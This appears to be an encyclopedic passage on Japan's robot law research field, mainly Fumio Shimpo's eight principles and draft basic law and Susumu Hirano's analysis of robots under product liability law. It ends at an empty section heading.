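# Japan's robot law movement and the Robot Law Society

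## How Japanese legal scholars began to build a field of robot law

Robot law (ロボット法) is the study of the legal questions that robots and artificial intelligence raise across all branches of law. In Japan the term refers to a field of research, not a statute. A group of legal scholars began to promote the field under that name in 2015, when drones, household robots and automated cars were starting to be used outside the laboratory. Its two best-known scholars are Fumio Shimpo (新保史生) of Keio University, who came to it from privacy law, and Susumu Hirano (平野晋) of Chuo University, who came from product liability.

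Japanese work on robots and law began before the field had a name. Fukuoka Prefecture had a special zone for testing robots from 2003. Weng, Sugahara and colleagues (2015) studied its legal effects in *Intersection of "Tokku" Special Zone, Robots, and the Law* and described it as the first in the world. Hirano published an article on robots and product liability in 2006. But these were separate pieces of work, and nobody had yet tried to combine them into a single field.

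### The preparatory meeting and the Study Group

The attempt to build a field of robot law in Japan began on 11 October 2015 with a preparatory meeting for a Robot Law Society (ロボット法学会). Shimpo gave a paper there, "Why 'Robot Law'?" (何故に「ロボット法」なのか), which proposed eight principles for the field. He cites it in *Robot and Artificial Intelligence Popularization and Legal Issues* (ロボットと人工知能の普及と法的課題, 2017), the printed version of a talk he gave in November 2016.

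The most useful record of what followed is a chronology of research bodies in Shimpo's 2018 slides for the Cabinet Office, *Consumer Protection Issues in the Use of AI, Robots, IoT and Big Data* (AI、ロボット、IoT及びビッグデータの活用における消費者保護をめぐる諸課題について). It begins with a session on robots and social institutions at a Keio research forum in November 2014. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence set up an ethics committee the next month, and in February 2015 a study group started to examine AI through philosophy, economics, law, politics and sociology together. The October meeting is the first entry devoted entirely to law. Shimpo noted beside it that the Robot Law Society had not been founded.

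The Robot Law Society had not been founded by July 2018, and no later founding is on record, so it appears to have remained a plan. Shimpo's chronology does not name the preparatory meeting's organisers, other speakers or audience, so the meeting's size is unknown and his own paper is the only identifiable part of the programme.

The Robot Law Study Group (ロボット法研究会) began on 21 May 2016 within an existing learned society, the Information Network Law Association (情報ネットワーク法学会), with Shimpo as its head. According to his chronology, it met regularly every year up to 2018 and discussed developments in robot law abroad, consumer protection and criminal law. He does not list its members. Forming a study group was a more modest step than founding a new society, because a study group can rely on its parent association for members and meetings.

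Officials had noticed the same gap in research. On 10 October 2015, the day before the preparatory meeting, staff of a social-research centre at the Japan Science and Technology Agency published a conference paper with a colleague from a government policy institute. In *Prior Research Trends on the Social Impact of AI and Robots* (人工知能やロボットの社会的影響に関する先行的研究動向), Nishishita (西下), Kaya (茅) and colleagues (2015) analysed the first grants that an American foundation had made for research on safe and beneficial AI. None of the 37 grants went to Asia. They concluded that Japan did not yet have a framework for studying such questions from the technical and the social side at once. In fiscal 2016 the same centre funded one, a project led by Shimpo called *Co-creating Future Social Institutions through Dialogue between Law, Economics, Management and AI and Robot Technology* (法・経済・経営とAI・ロボット技術の対話による将来の社会制度の共創).

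### Why 2015

Government policy was one reason for the timing. In February 2015 the government adopted the New Robot Strategy (ロボット新戦略), which highlighted that robots were becoming autonomous, turning into information terminals and joining networks. A council of industry, government and universities took up the work.

Drones and automated driving made the legal questions urgent. Parliament quickly amended the aviation law to deal with drones. Cars were harder, partly because responsibility was split between ministries. In his 2016 talk, Shimpo noted that the economy ministry dealt with the car itself and the transport ministry with safety standards and inspections. He also used speed limits to show how an old rule can cause problems for a new machine. The general limit on Tokyo's Metropolitan Expressway is 60 km/h, and 40 km/h on one central stretch. Because automated cars are supposed to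 obey these limits, Shimpo doubted that a road they shared with human drivers would see the promised relief from congestion.

Shimpo also made an economic argument. Japan led the world in industrial robots and made many of the parts in other firms' products, yet the drones, smartphones and cleaning robots on sale were often foreign. He described this as winning on technology and losing in business, and linked the danger to the lack of legal debate. This link is the weakest part of his case, because he gives no example in the talk of a Japanese product that failed for lack of legal preparation. In his 2018 slides, he argues more carefully that developers hold back even where no rule forbids their work, because they are unsure of their legal position.

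The third influence was American. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, chaired the fourth annual We Robot conference on robotics, law and policy in Seattle in April 2015 (Robohub 2015, *#WeRobot 2015 on now in Seattle*). In the same year he published "Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw" in the *California Law Review*. The article argues that robots will force lawyers to rethink the law in different ways than the internet did, when it made them rethink rules about information. Robots combine information that can be freely copied and spread with the capacity for physical harm, which software alone lacks. Calo adds that robots can behave in useful ways that their makers did not foresee, and that people tend to treat them as more than objects.

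Shimpo argued for a separate robot law because problems were moving from the virtual world to the real one. Most people, he said, regard a computer virus as somebody else's trouble, but malware in a household robot or a moving car can cause an accident. Shimpo (2018) makes the same point in *The Principal Japanese AI and Robot Law*, where he expects the internet's security failures to recur in a form that can injure people.

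The American work reached Japanese officials quickly. In 2016 Calo, Michael Froomkin and Ian Kerr published the collection *Robot Law*. Kerr justified it in the *Media Advisory* (2016) for its launch by saying that law was "currently ill-equipped" for the social problems robots would create. On 16 May 2016, five days before the Study Group started, a subcommittee of the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) heard a report on that year's We Robot conference, according to the ministry's minutes (2016). Hirano quoted Calo and Froomkin to MIC's law study group in his slides of February 2018, *The Product Liability of Robots* (ロボットの製造物責任), to show that robotics would be as disruptive as the internet.

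### What counts as a robot

Robot law needs a working definition of a robot. Japan's economy ministry defines one as something that has sensors, an intelligence and control system, and a drive system. Shimpo objects that this definition is geared towards industrial robots. He also gave an American definition from Calo's article, under which a robot can perceive its surroundings, can process what it perceives, and is organised to act directly on those surroundings. The Strauss Center (2016), a research centre at the University of Texas, used the computer scientists' shorthand for this definition, "sense, think, act", in *Robots in American Law*, its notice of a talk by Calo.

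The Japanese and American definitions are closer than Shimpo's contrast suggests, since the sensors, control systems and drives in the Japanese version perform the sensing, processing and acting in the American one. But the Japanese version lists only components and leaves out the setting, so it does not distinguish an arm behind a factory fence from a machine lifting a patient out of bed. That is a serious omission for a lawyer, because who can get hurt depends largely on the setting. The American version includes the surroundings but does not specify how far the machine decides for itself. Read literally, it would cover a thermostat that switches on a boiler. Neither definition includes networking, although it was one of the three changes in the New Robot Strategy.

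Both definitions also exclude software that has no body. Yet Shimpo's own list of problems includes fraudulent telephone calls made by AI, and contracts that customers make with an AI they believe is a person. The field has always been broader than its name, which may be why its scholars came to speak of "AI and robot law".

Technical standards avoid the difficulty by defining each kind of robot separately. The Japanese standard for industrial robots requires automatic control, programmable tasks and industrial use. A separate set of standards, in force from April 2016, covers robots that assist people in daily life and divides them into mobile machines, machines people wear and machines people ride.

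### The legal terms

Four legal ideas recur throughout the Japanese debate. One is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. It depends on whether the person could have foreseen the harm. Shimpo saw a problem with applying this to AI, because if an AI makes its own decision outside human control, it is hard to blame the developer for not foreseeing the result.

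Under product liability, a maker is liable for harm caused by a defect in its product, even without proof of negligence. Masahiro Sugawa of Niigata University discussed the limits of Japan's 1994 Product Liability Act in a December 2015 lecture, *The Internet of Things, Machine-to-Machine Systems and Legal Issues in Consumer Business* (コンシューマ向けビジネスにおけるIoT/M2Mと法的課題). Sugawa (2015) explained that the Act applies to things, which the Civil Code defines as tangible objects, so it covers a defective robot but not a program supplied on its own. He added that people had lately been asking whether an AI could itself be liable if it was negligent. The German law professor Georg Borges had just lectured at Keio University on whether SoftBank's household robot Pepper required new legislation, according to the university's notice (2015), *Academic Lecture by Professor Georg Borges*.

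Soft law consists of guidelines and principles that courts do not enforce directly, such as the guidelines on AI that MIC's expert groups produced from 2017. A basic law (基本法) is a statute that sets goals and duties for policy in a field and usually imposes few direct penalties. The AI Promotion Act of May 2025 is largely a law of this kind. In its autumn newsletter, the law firm Oh-Ebashi (2025) describes the Act as a statement of policy objectives, not a set of rules aimed at private companies. Shimpo came to prefer a basic law to non-binding principles, and he proposed one in *The Pathway from Non-Binding Principles to Universal Principles* (Shimpo, 2020).

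### Mapping the field

Shimpo often complained that nobody had a systematic view of what there was to discuss. His answer was *A Bird's-Eye View of Robot Law Issues by Field of Law* (ロボット法をめぐる法領域別課題の鳥瞰), which appeared in the first volume of the journal *Information Law Studies* (情報法制研究). There Shimpo (2017) goes through constitutional, administrative, civil and criminal law, and argues that the existing system is unlikely to cope with every serious problem that autonomous robots will bring. His 2018 slides contain an outline of the same survey:

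- Constitutional law: autonomous weapons and security, privacy, equality, free expression, due process, work, and the effect of AI on democracy.
- Administrative law: automated cars on public roads, drones, radio spectrum for controlling robots, and rules for particular sectors such as medicine and finance.
- Civil law: accidents and product liability, consumer protection, contracts, intellectual property, and medical and nursing care.
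- Criminal law: crimes that people commit with robots or AI, and the use of both by the police.

In the criminal law part of his slides, Shimpo separates crimes in which using the robot is lawful in itself, such as flying a small drone through a gap in a window to steal a company's secrets, from those in which the use is already unlawful, such as hacking a robot to make it commit the crime. Japan's law against unauthorised computer access covers someone who hacks a robot over a network, but not someone who stands in front of it and rewrites its program by hand. Shimpo also cites the developer of Winny, a file-sharing program, whom prosecutors charged with assisting copyright infringement and the courts acquitted for lack of intent. Shimpo asks how far an AI developer's liability would extend when a robot acting by itself takes part in a crime.

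Shimpo's 2016 talk partly answers the possible objection that such a long list just applies every area of law to robots. He proposed separating uses of AI that injure people or violate their rights, which need action as soon as possible, from uses that are merely unpleasant, such as very accurate sales pressure. He also used the 2018 slides to correct the misunderstandings that the aim was to pass a statute called the Robot Law and that liability after accidents was the main question. He thought Japan paid too little attention to the advantage of writing the rules and the international standards.

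### Two scholars and their government work

Shimpo is a professor in Keio's Faculty of Policy Management. The presentations Keio University lists for him from 2010 to 2014 are almost all about privacy and data protection. By 2016 he sat on MIC's expert conference on AI networks and the Cabinet Office's panel on AI and human society, chaired a Kanagawa Prefecture council on living with robots, and was a vice-chair of the OECD working party on information security and privacy. The list also includes an appearance at We Robot in 2019 and, a month later, a talk on AI and robots to a conference of civil and family court judges.

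Hirano had a different background, outlined in Chuo University's syllabus (2025) for his master's course, *Special Topics in AI and Robot Information Law* (AI・ロボット情報法特論). He worked at Fuji Heavy Industries, now Subaru, from 1984 to 1993, where he dealt with product liability suits in the United States. He qualified as a lawyer in New York, later ran the legal office of the telephone company NTT Docomo, and moved to Chuo in 2004. He has served on AI panels for MIC, the Cabinet Office and the OECD. MIC's subcommittee on law and risk made him its deputy head at its first meeting in February 2016, according to the minutes (2016).

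### The field in 2025 and 2026

Hirano's course is good evidence that robot law is now an established subject. The syllabus refers to "AI and robot law" as the usual name of a research field, and its 14 classes cover topics including hiring algorithms, product liability, automated cars and robot weapons. The textbook is the 2024 edition of his own *Robot Law*. The legal publisher Yuhikaku has also published a volume that covers robots and AI by branch of law. In October 2025 a Keio research group published a book on the law of cybernetic avatars, which include robots that stand in for the person operating them, and held a symposium on it, according to the CPS Research Group (2025).

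Engineers and philosophers have also taken part. In 2021 a research committee issued the *FY2020 Report of the Research Committee on Robot Law and Ethics* (ロボットの法及び倫理に関する研究専門委員会 2020年度報告書; Inatani and Asada 2021). Tatsuhiko Inatani, a Kyoto University law professor, chaired the committee, and Shimpo was one of its three secretaries. Its 12 members included the roboticist Minoru Asada and a novelist.

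The expert groups suggest that the field grew while the name "robot law" became less common. MIC's July 2026 roster, *Subgroups of the Information and Communications Law Study Group* (情報通信法学研究会 分科会構成), lists 53 members, 49 of them in the AI subgroup. Hirano is marked as a subgroup head, evidently of the AI subgroup, and Shimpo is a member, as he was on the April 2025 roster. The July 2026 roster groups members by specialism, from constitutional law to legal philosophy, and has no heading for robot law.

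Something similar has happened in the learned societies. In March 2026 a study group on AI network law and policy met at Osaka University to discuss, among other things, AI that estimates the risk of child abuse, a subject that does not involve robots. The programme (2026) lists Masaki Fukuda as the group's head and Satoshi Narihara as a discussant. Both had worked on the ministry's side at the 2016 subcommittee and now teach at universities.

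The government has returned to the question of who is liable when AI causes harm. By March 2026, a study group on civil liability for the use of AI had reached its fourth meeting, and another on AI robotics strategy had just begun (Ishikawa, Hattori and Yamazaki, 2026, *Japanese policy and regulatory developments*). In November, a government panel opened talks on AI liability (Nippon.com, 2026, *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability*).

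## Fumio Shimpo's eight principles and his draft basic law

Shimpo's best-known proposal is a list of eight principles, which he presented in October 2015 and labelled tentative. He meant it as a shared starting point for anyone thinking about how society should use robots. By December 2019 he had concluded that such principles needed the force of law, and he sketched a statute in *Do AI Principles Work?* (AI原則は機能するか？), his slides for MIC's law study group.

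### What the principles would require

The slides give each principle a Japanese and an English name but no explanation. Five of the names match principles in the OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines, which define them. Readers have to work out what the list means in practice from those definitions and from the problems Shimpo raises elsewhere. The principles could apply, for example, to a household robot that fetches things, reminds its owner to take medicine, and has a camera, a microphone and a network connection.

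1. Humans first (人間第一). People's safety comes before the robot's task. The maker would have to design the robot to stop for a toddler on the floor, even if the medicine then arrives late.
2. Obedience to orders (命令服従). The robot does what its user tells it to do, so the maker would at least have to provide a stop command that always works. The name leaves open whose orders count when the owner, a visiting nurse and a child all speak to it.
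3. Confidentiality (秘密保持). The robot hears family arguments and holds a record of its owner's pills. Neither the maker nor a repair firm could pass this on.
4. Limits on use (利用制限). Under the OECD guidelines, an organisation may use personal data only for the purposes it has specified, unless the person consents or the law allows it. A maker that maps rooms so that the robot can find its way could not sell the floor plans to advertisers.
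5. Safety safeguards (安全保護). The OECD principle is about protecting data from loss and unauthorised access. A hacked robot can also hurt someone, so the maker would have to supply security updates and the owner would have to install them.
6. Openness and transparency (公開・透明性). The maker would publish what the robot records and where it sends the recordings. "Transparency" is Shimpo's addition to the OECD's "openness", and may extend to how the robot reaches its decisions.
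7. Individual participation (個人参加). People can find out what data an organisation holds about them and challenge it. This would protect a guest whom the camera filmed as well as the owner.
8. Responsibility (責任). Somebody identifiable has to answer for compliance with the rest of the list. Shimpo's English name is "Accountability", which in the OECD guidelines does not mean paying damages after an accident, although the Japanese word can cover both.

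The limits on use could also apply to the robot itself. In his 2018 slides, Shimpo warned of "function creep", in which people use a function in ways its designers never intended. For example, a family might use the medicine robot to spy on a paid carer. A limit on data alone would cover any recording but not other misuse of the robot.

### Asimov's laws and the OECD's principles

In the *I, Robot* stories, Isaac Asimov gave robots three laws. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless this conflicts with either of the others. Shimpo's first two principles closely resemble Asimov's first two laws, but none of his principles corresponds to the third.

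Shimpo objects that Asimov's laws are ideas, not legal norms, and his 2016 talk called for something with legal force. Asimov also addressed his laws to robots, which would have to understand harm to obey them. Shimpo's principles are much easier to turn into law because most of them make sense only as duties of people and companies. A robot cannot publish a data policy or answer to a regulator.

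Asimov ranked his laws, so his robot must refuse if its owner orders it to push a visitor downstairs. Shimpo's list puts humans first, which suggests the same answer, but it has no rule for conflicts between principles.

Shimpo draws the link with the OECD himself. A note beside the list explains that he referred to the eight privacy principles, while also looking ahead to the singularity, the point at which machines would overtake human intelligence. He does not set out the two lists side by side. Doing so shows how closely he followed the older one:

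| | OECD privacy principles (1980) | Shimpo's principles (2015) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Collection limitation | Humans first |
| 2 | Data quality | Obedience to orders |
| 3 | Purpose specification | Confidentiality |
| 4 | Use limitation | Limits on use |
| 5 | Security safeguards | Safety safeguards |
| 6 | Openness | Openness and transparency |
| 7 | Individual participation | Individual participation |
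| 8 | Accountability | Responsibility |

Shimpo kept the last five OECD principles in their original places and replaced the first three. In 2018 he worried about robots whose cameras, microphones and sensors constantly record their surroundings, but he had dropped collection limitation, the OECD principle that deals most directly with this. He also dropped purpose specification, although the OECD's limit on use depends on it, because nobody can tell whether a maker has gone beyond its purpose if it never had to state one. Japan's data protection law already makes businesses specify a purpose, which reduces the problem in Japan, but Shimpo meant his list for other countries too.

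The borrowing also fits poorly with Shimpo's claim that robot law is a separate field. His 2019 slides distinguish information law, which deals with intangible information, from robot law, which deals with autonomous physical machines. Yet more than half of his robot principles come from information law. Those principles are better suited to the recordings a household robot makes than to the risk that it will knock someone over.

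### Why settle principles early

Shimpo's best argument is the history of the OECD privacy guidelines. The OECD adopted them in September 1980 as a non-binding recommendation, and countries around the world later based privacy laws on their eight principles. He concludes that even a non-binding principle can become a concrete legal rule if it has universal appeal. The same could happen with principles for robots, and the country that proposed them would have a head start.

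He adds that the OECD left the eight principles unchanged in its 2013 revision, which he takes as confirmation that they are universal. This is much weaker evidence than the spread of national laws. By his own account, the members left the principles alone because they could not agree on how to expand them. They disagreed about whether to treat privacy as a fundamental right, as the EU wanted, or to give more weight to new services such as cloud computing and social networks.

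Shimpo had a reason to hurry because the EU's RoboLaw project, which cost about €1.5 million, had published guidelines on regulating robotics in September 2014. He credits the project as the first attempt to examine the legal problems systematically, but notes that it worked through particular kinds of robot and did not arrive at a general scheme, which left room for someone to propose one.

Shimpo argues that lawyers should design the principles of robot law in advance instead of thinking them up afterwards, an approach he provisionally calls Robot Law by Design. The name recalls "privacy by design", which means building privacy protection into a product from the start. Shimpo's version is about the timing of the rules, but it would also help engineers. If the maker of the household robot knows before launch that guests may ask to see or erase recordings of themselves, it can build in a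 way to find those recordings. Adding this feature to a million robots already in people's homes would be much harder.

Shimpo expects AI that keeps developing to produce results nobody planned, so he partly accepts the objection that nobody can write rules for machines that do not exist yet. General principles handle unexpected developments better than detailed rules do, and the OECD's principles survived the arrival of the internet. But Shimpo has not shown that the approach would work for robots. In both his 2018 and 2019 slides, he asks whether a "by design" response is possible but does not answer.

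Shimpo also presented the eight principles at an international symposium co-hosted by the economy ministry in September 2016. The day before, he had argued that AI and robots needed basic principles on a call with the OECD working party of which he was a vice-chair. The working party agreed to add a phrase about "paying due attention to emergence of new technologies" to its mandate. Shimpo presents this as the start of the call for OECD principles on AI, which the organisation adopted in May 2019. The phrase mentions neither AI nor principles, so it is weak evidence that he influenced those principles.

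### What he told the Consumer Commission

On 12 July 2018 Shimpo told the Consumer Commission, a Cabinet Office body, that robot law did not mean a statute of that name. On his slide, he presented this as a reply to concerns in industry and among developers. He wanted to separate regulation that gets in the way from regulation that is needed but missing, and he denied that the aim was to demand absolute safety.

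Shimpo's presentation covers much more than accident liability, though people might mistake that for the main question because the next slide is about who should be liable when an AI causes harm by acting on its own. The most concrete proposal is an "AI Consumer Contract Act", which Shimpo imagined for sales in which an AI uses detailed profiling to persuade the customer. If the business failed to make sure beforehand that customers knew they were dealing with an AI, any order the AI had persuaded them to place would be void.

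Suppose a household robot learns that its owner is lonely in the evenings and recommends a subscription then. Nobody is injured and the robot has no defect, so accident law provides no remedy. Shimpo thought a debate about liability would miss problems like this.

### The critique of AI principles and the draft basic law

By December 2019, AI principles were no longer scarce. Shimpo's slides list 97 sets of principles, guidelines and reports from governments, companies and other bodies. About ten Japanese companies had published AI principles, and he predicted a boom in 2020, with many more companies adapting the ones MIC had already drafted. He mocked the likely result as principles "of the principles, by the principles, for the principles", because he feared that companies would copy them from one another and publish them as a formality, as had happened with privacy policies.

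Shimpo also criticized the government. Japan had been early to draft principles for AI research, but they had not reached researchers. Japan kept listing non-binding items while the EU was turning its ethics guidelines into proposed rules. He wanted a single set of principles because each new set made the others matter less.

Shimpo's answer was a Basic Act on Promoting the Use of Emerging Technologies (新興技術活用推進基本法). The sketch fills one slide and has 19 headings in two groups. The first group contains the basic ideas and some general duties:

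- letting everyone share the benefits of emerging technology
- economic reform and international competitiveness
- a more comfortable life, lively regions and better local welfare
- dividing the work between the state, local government and the private sector
- narrowing gaps in access to the technology, and dealing with new social problems
- legislation, statistics and public understanding

The second group sets the direction of policy. It covers world-class research, education and training, commercial transactions, use by government and in public services, the safety of the technology, and international cooperation.

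Shimpo noted on the slide that he had modelled the sketch on Japan's IT Basic Act of 2000, using the word "copy". He offered it as material for brainstorming, so it would be unfair to judge it as a finished bill, but it still does not do what he wanted a statute to do. He introduced it as the next step after the eight principles, yet safety is the only one that clearly appears in it. Confidentiality, limits on use, individual participation and responsibility are missing. The draft would give the owner of the household robot no new rights against its maker and would place no new duties on the maker. It is a law for promoting technology, much like the AI law Japan enacted in 2025.

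In *Have Our General AI Principles Worked?*, the article that followed the talk, Shimpo (2020) still prefers a basic law but suggests that the government could instead announce a decision and then make rules that incorporate the principles. That would be closer to what happened with the OECD's privacy principles.

Taken literally, the 2018 and 2019 statements are consistent. In 2018 Shimpo rejected a statute called "Robot Law" as the purpose of the field, but he did not reject legislation, since he suggested a consumer contract law in the same presentation. The 2019 sketch covers emerging technology in general, and a basic law of this kind should not frighten developers. His emphasis shifted from reassuring industry in 2018 to a greater worry in 2019 that voluntary principles would achieve nothing. The two statements are still in tension, because a statute containing the eight principles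 would effectively be a robot law, and the sketch avoids this only by leaving most of them out.

### Robots that urge people to obey the law

In his next large project, Shimpo asked whether robots could get people to comply with the law, rather than the usual question of how robots can comply with it. A precursor of this idea appears in the outline of his November 2017 talk to MIC's law study group, which lists autonomous robots in law enforcement, a provisional principle of "law-governed robots" in public administration, and the fear of a real Big Brother.

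The project ran from 2019 to 2023 with ¥73.4 million in direct funding. Shimpo's final report (2024), *Research and Development of Communicative Intelligence Systems and Legal / Social Norms for Social Implementation*, describes the trials only in outline. They concerned robots delivering legally required notices in conversation, such as telling people why an organisation is collecting their data. The researchers also proposed that robots brief participants in experiments, explaining the purpose, procedure and restrictions and then checking that each person had understood.

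This is a sensible place to start, because few people read written notices and a robot can ask questions. But the final report does not give the number of participants, compare the method with a paper notice or include any measured effect on behaviour. Its claim that the method should be effective is therefore a hypothesis.

Keio University's *Papers*, its list of Shimpo's publications, includes a December 2023 conference paper that may report a measured result. Written with the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro and others, it covers the effect of robot notification on getting permission to use personal information. A higher rate of permission could mean that people understood the request better, or that they found it harder to refuse a friendly machine, which is the kind of influence Shimpo warned the Consumer Commission about.

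The best-documented part of the project is its discussions with the public. The team held 21 events with Miraikan, the national science museum in Tokyo, and its online talks had drawn more than 25,000 views by January 2024. One discussion was about when people would want a robot to pretend it had not seen something, which is a hard question for a law-compliance robot. If the household robot sees its owner pick up the car keys after several drinks, it should presumably object. If the owner then tells it to be quiet, the principle of obedience conflicts with the safety of other road users. Calling the police would also breach confidentiality.

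Shimpo wrote that the project would start by looking at robot use with the robot as the main actor, in place of a human-centred view. This sharpens the conflict, because it is hard to reconcile with a list that begins with "humans first", unless the robot represents other people whom the law protects. The final report does not discuss the conflict. The project's clearest legal success came from separate work, when a court drew on team member Shinichiro Harada's research into the personality rights of people who perform online as animated characters.

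### Autonomous weapons

Shimpo chose weapons as the hardest test of whether principles work. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS) Confronting the Robot Law Perspectives* (Shimpo, 2020) follows the international talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons. Informal expert meetings began in 2014 and formal ones in 2017. By 2018 the talks had produced ten possible guiding principles, and the 2019 report added one on how people and machines interact. Under these principles, humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, and accountability cannot pass to a machine. States should not describe the technology as if it were human or hold back its peaceful uses.

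Shimpo thought a ban on autonomous weapons would be practically impossible because, unlike nuclear weapons, they do not require advanced technology. Anyone can fit a weapon to a drone that costs a few hundred dollars, and campaigns against such weapons will not dissuade terrorists. He saw separate dangers in using autonomous weapons, in not using them (which could upset the military balance), and in simply opposing them. The greatest risk, in his view, was refusing to discuss the subject. He aimed this partly at Japanese universities, where reluctance to do military research could also discourage research on regulation. He doubted that Japan could lead on disarmament, but thought its experience in drafting AI principles would be useful.

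His argument against a ban is too hasty. Laws against murder do not stop every murderer, and a treaty can restrain armies even if terrorists ignore it. The convention he was writing about already bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. His slides also do not apply the eight principles to weapons, although a machine that decides on its own to kill is the clearest challenge to "humans first".

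### Standards

Technical standards are another way to put principles into practice. In June 2025 Shimpo published *The Intersection of Laws Applicable to Robots with ISO Standards and JIS Standards* (ロボットに適用される法令とISO標準・JIS規格の交点), on how statutes intersect with international ISO standards and Japan's JIS standards. His 2018 slides had already shown how international standards enter Japanese practice. Japan's 2016 standards for robots that assist people in daily life followed ISO 13482, a safety standard issued in February 2014. For industrial robots, one standard covers how the maker designs the machine, and another covers how a firm installs it and combines it with other equipment.

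A standard is more useful than a principle to the maker of the household robot, because engineers can test the robot against it. A standard is not binding by itself, but a statute can refer to it, and a court can consider it when deciding whether a product was safe enough. A standard like ISO 13482 can help the maker keep the robot from crushing someone's hand, but it does not give a guest the right to see what the robot's camera recorded.

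## Susumu Hirano's account of robots and product liability

Hirano starts with accidents, whereas Shimpo thought that a debate about accident liability would miss many of the problems robots cause. Hirano asks how a court should deal with a machine that injures someone when nobody could fully control it or can explain what it did. He set out this approach in *Robot Law* (ロボット法), published by Kobundo in November 2017, and worked through the liability questions in slides and a journal article in 2018.

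### The book and its reception

The prologue explains what robot law is and why it is needed. Chapters 1 to 4 describe the origins, culture, definition, features and types of robots. Chapter 5, the legal core, covers uncontrollability and opacity, meaning that people may be unable to control an AI robot or see why it acted. Chapter 6 discusses robots and consciousness, and chapter 7 collects AI principles from expert groups in Japan and abroad. A notice for the enlarged edition of 2019 introduces the subject through Asimov's three laws and the question of what would happen if a robot injured someone, rebelled or acquired emotions.

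Hirano often uses films to explain legal ideas. In *Blade Runner*, an artificial human says that its kind are "physical", not computers, which Hirano links to Calo's argument that robots combine information with physical harm. He treats the four-year lifespan of the film's artificial humans as a kill switch, a device for stopping a machine that has gone out of control. He compares a malfunctioning AI to HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that is ready to kill astronauts to complete its mission. HAL is an awkward example of a malfunction, because a machine that pursues its mission too single-mindedly may be working as its makers designed it.

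Fiction may also affect the law directly. Hirano noted in his February 2018 slides that the public had ideas about robots long before real ones existed. Japanese courts judge a product partly by the safety people expect of it, so those ideas could influence how safe a court requires a robot to be.

Kento Ikeda (2021), a doctoral student at Osaka University, reviewed the enlarged edition in the journal *Mirai Kyōsō* (未来共創). He had expected an argument about how the law should change, but found mostly court cases, guidelines and background facts. He thought the book explained too little for an introduction and covered too many topics for a specialist work of 339 pages. But he also saw its breadth as a strength, because few people had heard of robot law and a beginner could get an overview of the field from one volume.

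Ikeda's criticism fits the chapter plan, which covers the legal core in one of seven chapters. His highest praise is harder to accept. He admired Hirano for saying that requirements such as safety, transparency and accountability are common sense, and that people who think they will stifle robot development lack common sense. Hirano's remark does not answer the opponents' argument, and he himself warned in 2018 that putting liability on the wrong company could discourage useful work.

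### The car is a product, but its software is not

In *AI Networks and Product Liability* (AIネットワークと製造物責任), Hirano (2018) applies the rule from Sugawa's lecture to AI: Japan's Product Liability Act does not cover AI on its own, but if AI makes a car unsafe, the car is defective.

The car's maker may then have to pay for a fault in AI that another company supplied. To recover the money, the maker has to prove that the AI caused the accident, and the AI's opacity may make this impossible. Hirano thinks this is unfair to the maker and bad for safety, because a supplier that never pays has little reason to improve its AI and can keep selling it too cheaply. If the car also exchanges data with roadside equipment, the fault could lie in the car's AI, elsewhere in the car, or in the equipment.

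An injured person can still sue the supplier for negligence, and the car maker can insist on a contract that provides for compensation and access to the AI's records. But a small firm that buys from a large AI company may not have the bargaining power to get such a contract.

Hirano argues in a footnote that extending the Act to software would go against the purpose of product liability, which began as a response to the flawed items that mass production inevitably turns out. But he also explains that the law's main concern has since shifted from flawed items to bad designs. A programming error in 100,000 cars is a bad design in this sense, so the law's origins are a weak reason to exclude it.

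Standalone software still appears to be outside the Act in December 2026. In April the economy ministry (METI) published its *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability* (2026), which explains how existing law applies to AI but does not change it. The Consumer Commission was still hearing evidence about the Act's problems on 29 June, according to its agenda (2026), and the government's new panel on AI liability started work only in November. The EU's revised directive treats software as a product, and member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's slides (2025) on the Japanese and European rules.

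### The three kinds of defect

Japanese scholars and courts generally divide defects into three kinds:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a loose brake cable in one car.
- A design defect is a fault in the design itself, so every car has it.
- A warning defect is a failure to give users proper information about a danger that the maker could not remove.

In both Japan and the United States, a maker must remove a danger through design if it can. For example, a warning about hackers in the manual would not excuse a maker for selling a car with no protection against them. Design and warnings matter most for automated cars, and Hirano concentrates on design.

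### Weighing the cost of a safer design

In his slides, Hirano tests the law on a connected car that injures someone after a hacker takes control of it. Researchers had shown in 2015 that they could hack a Jeep Cherokee.

American courts usually decide whether a design is defective with a risk-utility test, which compares the costs and benefits of making the product safer. The claimant must propose a reasonable alternative design, in this case a car with better security, and then show that it was unreasonable for the maker to leave this design out. Without the second step, a claimant could win with any improvement thought of after the accident, even one that spoiled the product or made it more dangerous in other ways.

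Some invented figures show how the comparison works. A maker has sold 100,000 cars and could secure all of them for 200 million yen, or 2,000 yen per car. Without the fix, it expects hackers to cause 10 accidents that cost 50 million yen each, and the fix would prevent all of them. In a second version, the fix sometimes makes cars ignore a genuine emergency command, and the resulting accidents cost 400 million yen.

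| Invented figures, in millions of yen | Fix works as planned | Fix creates new dangers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cost of the fix | 200 | 200 |
| Cost of new accidents | 0 | 400 |
| Total cost | 200 | 600 |
| Cost of accidents prevented | 500 | 500 |
| Net benefit | 300 | −100 |

In the first version, leaving out the fix saves the maker 200 million yen and costs accident victims 500 million, so the design is probably defective. In the second, the fix costs 100 million yen more than it saves, so the maker has good reason to leave it out. Hirano cites the American case *Dawson v. Chrysler* (1980) on the problem of designs that protect one person but may put others in greater danger.

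Even in the second version, the fix makes the cars safer overall, because it prevents 500 million yen of harm and causes 400 million. It fails only when the court also counts the 200 million yen the maker would spend. The American Law Institute's restatement of product liability law, which Hirano quotes, rejects an alternative design that adds dangers "of equal or greater magnitude". The new dangers here are smaller, so the maker would have to rely on the expense of the fix to defend its original design.

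The result also depends heavily on how many accidents the maker forecasts. The original fix breaks even at four, so a maker that expects three can defend leaving it out. A kind of attack that has rarely happened is hard to forecast reliably.

### What people expect of the car

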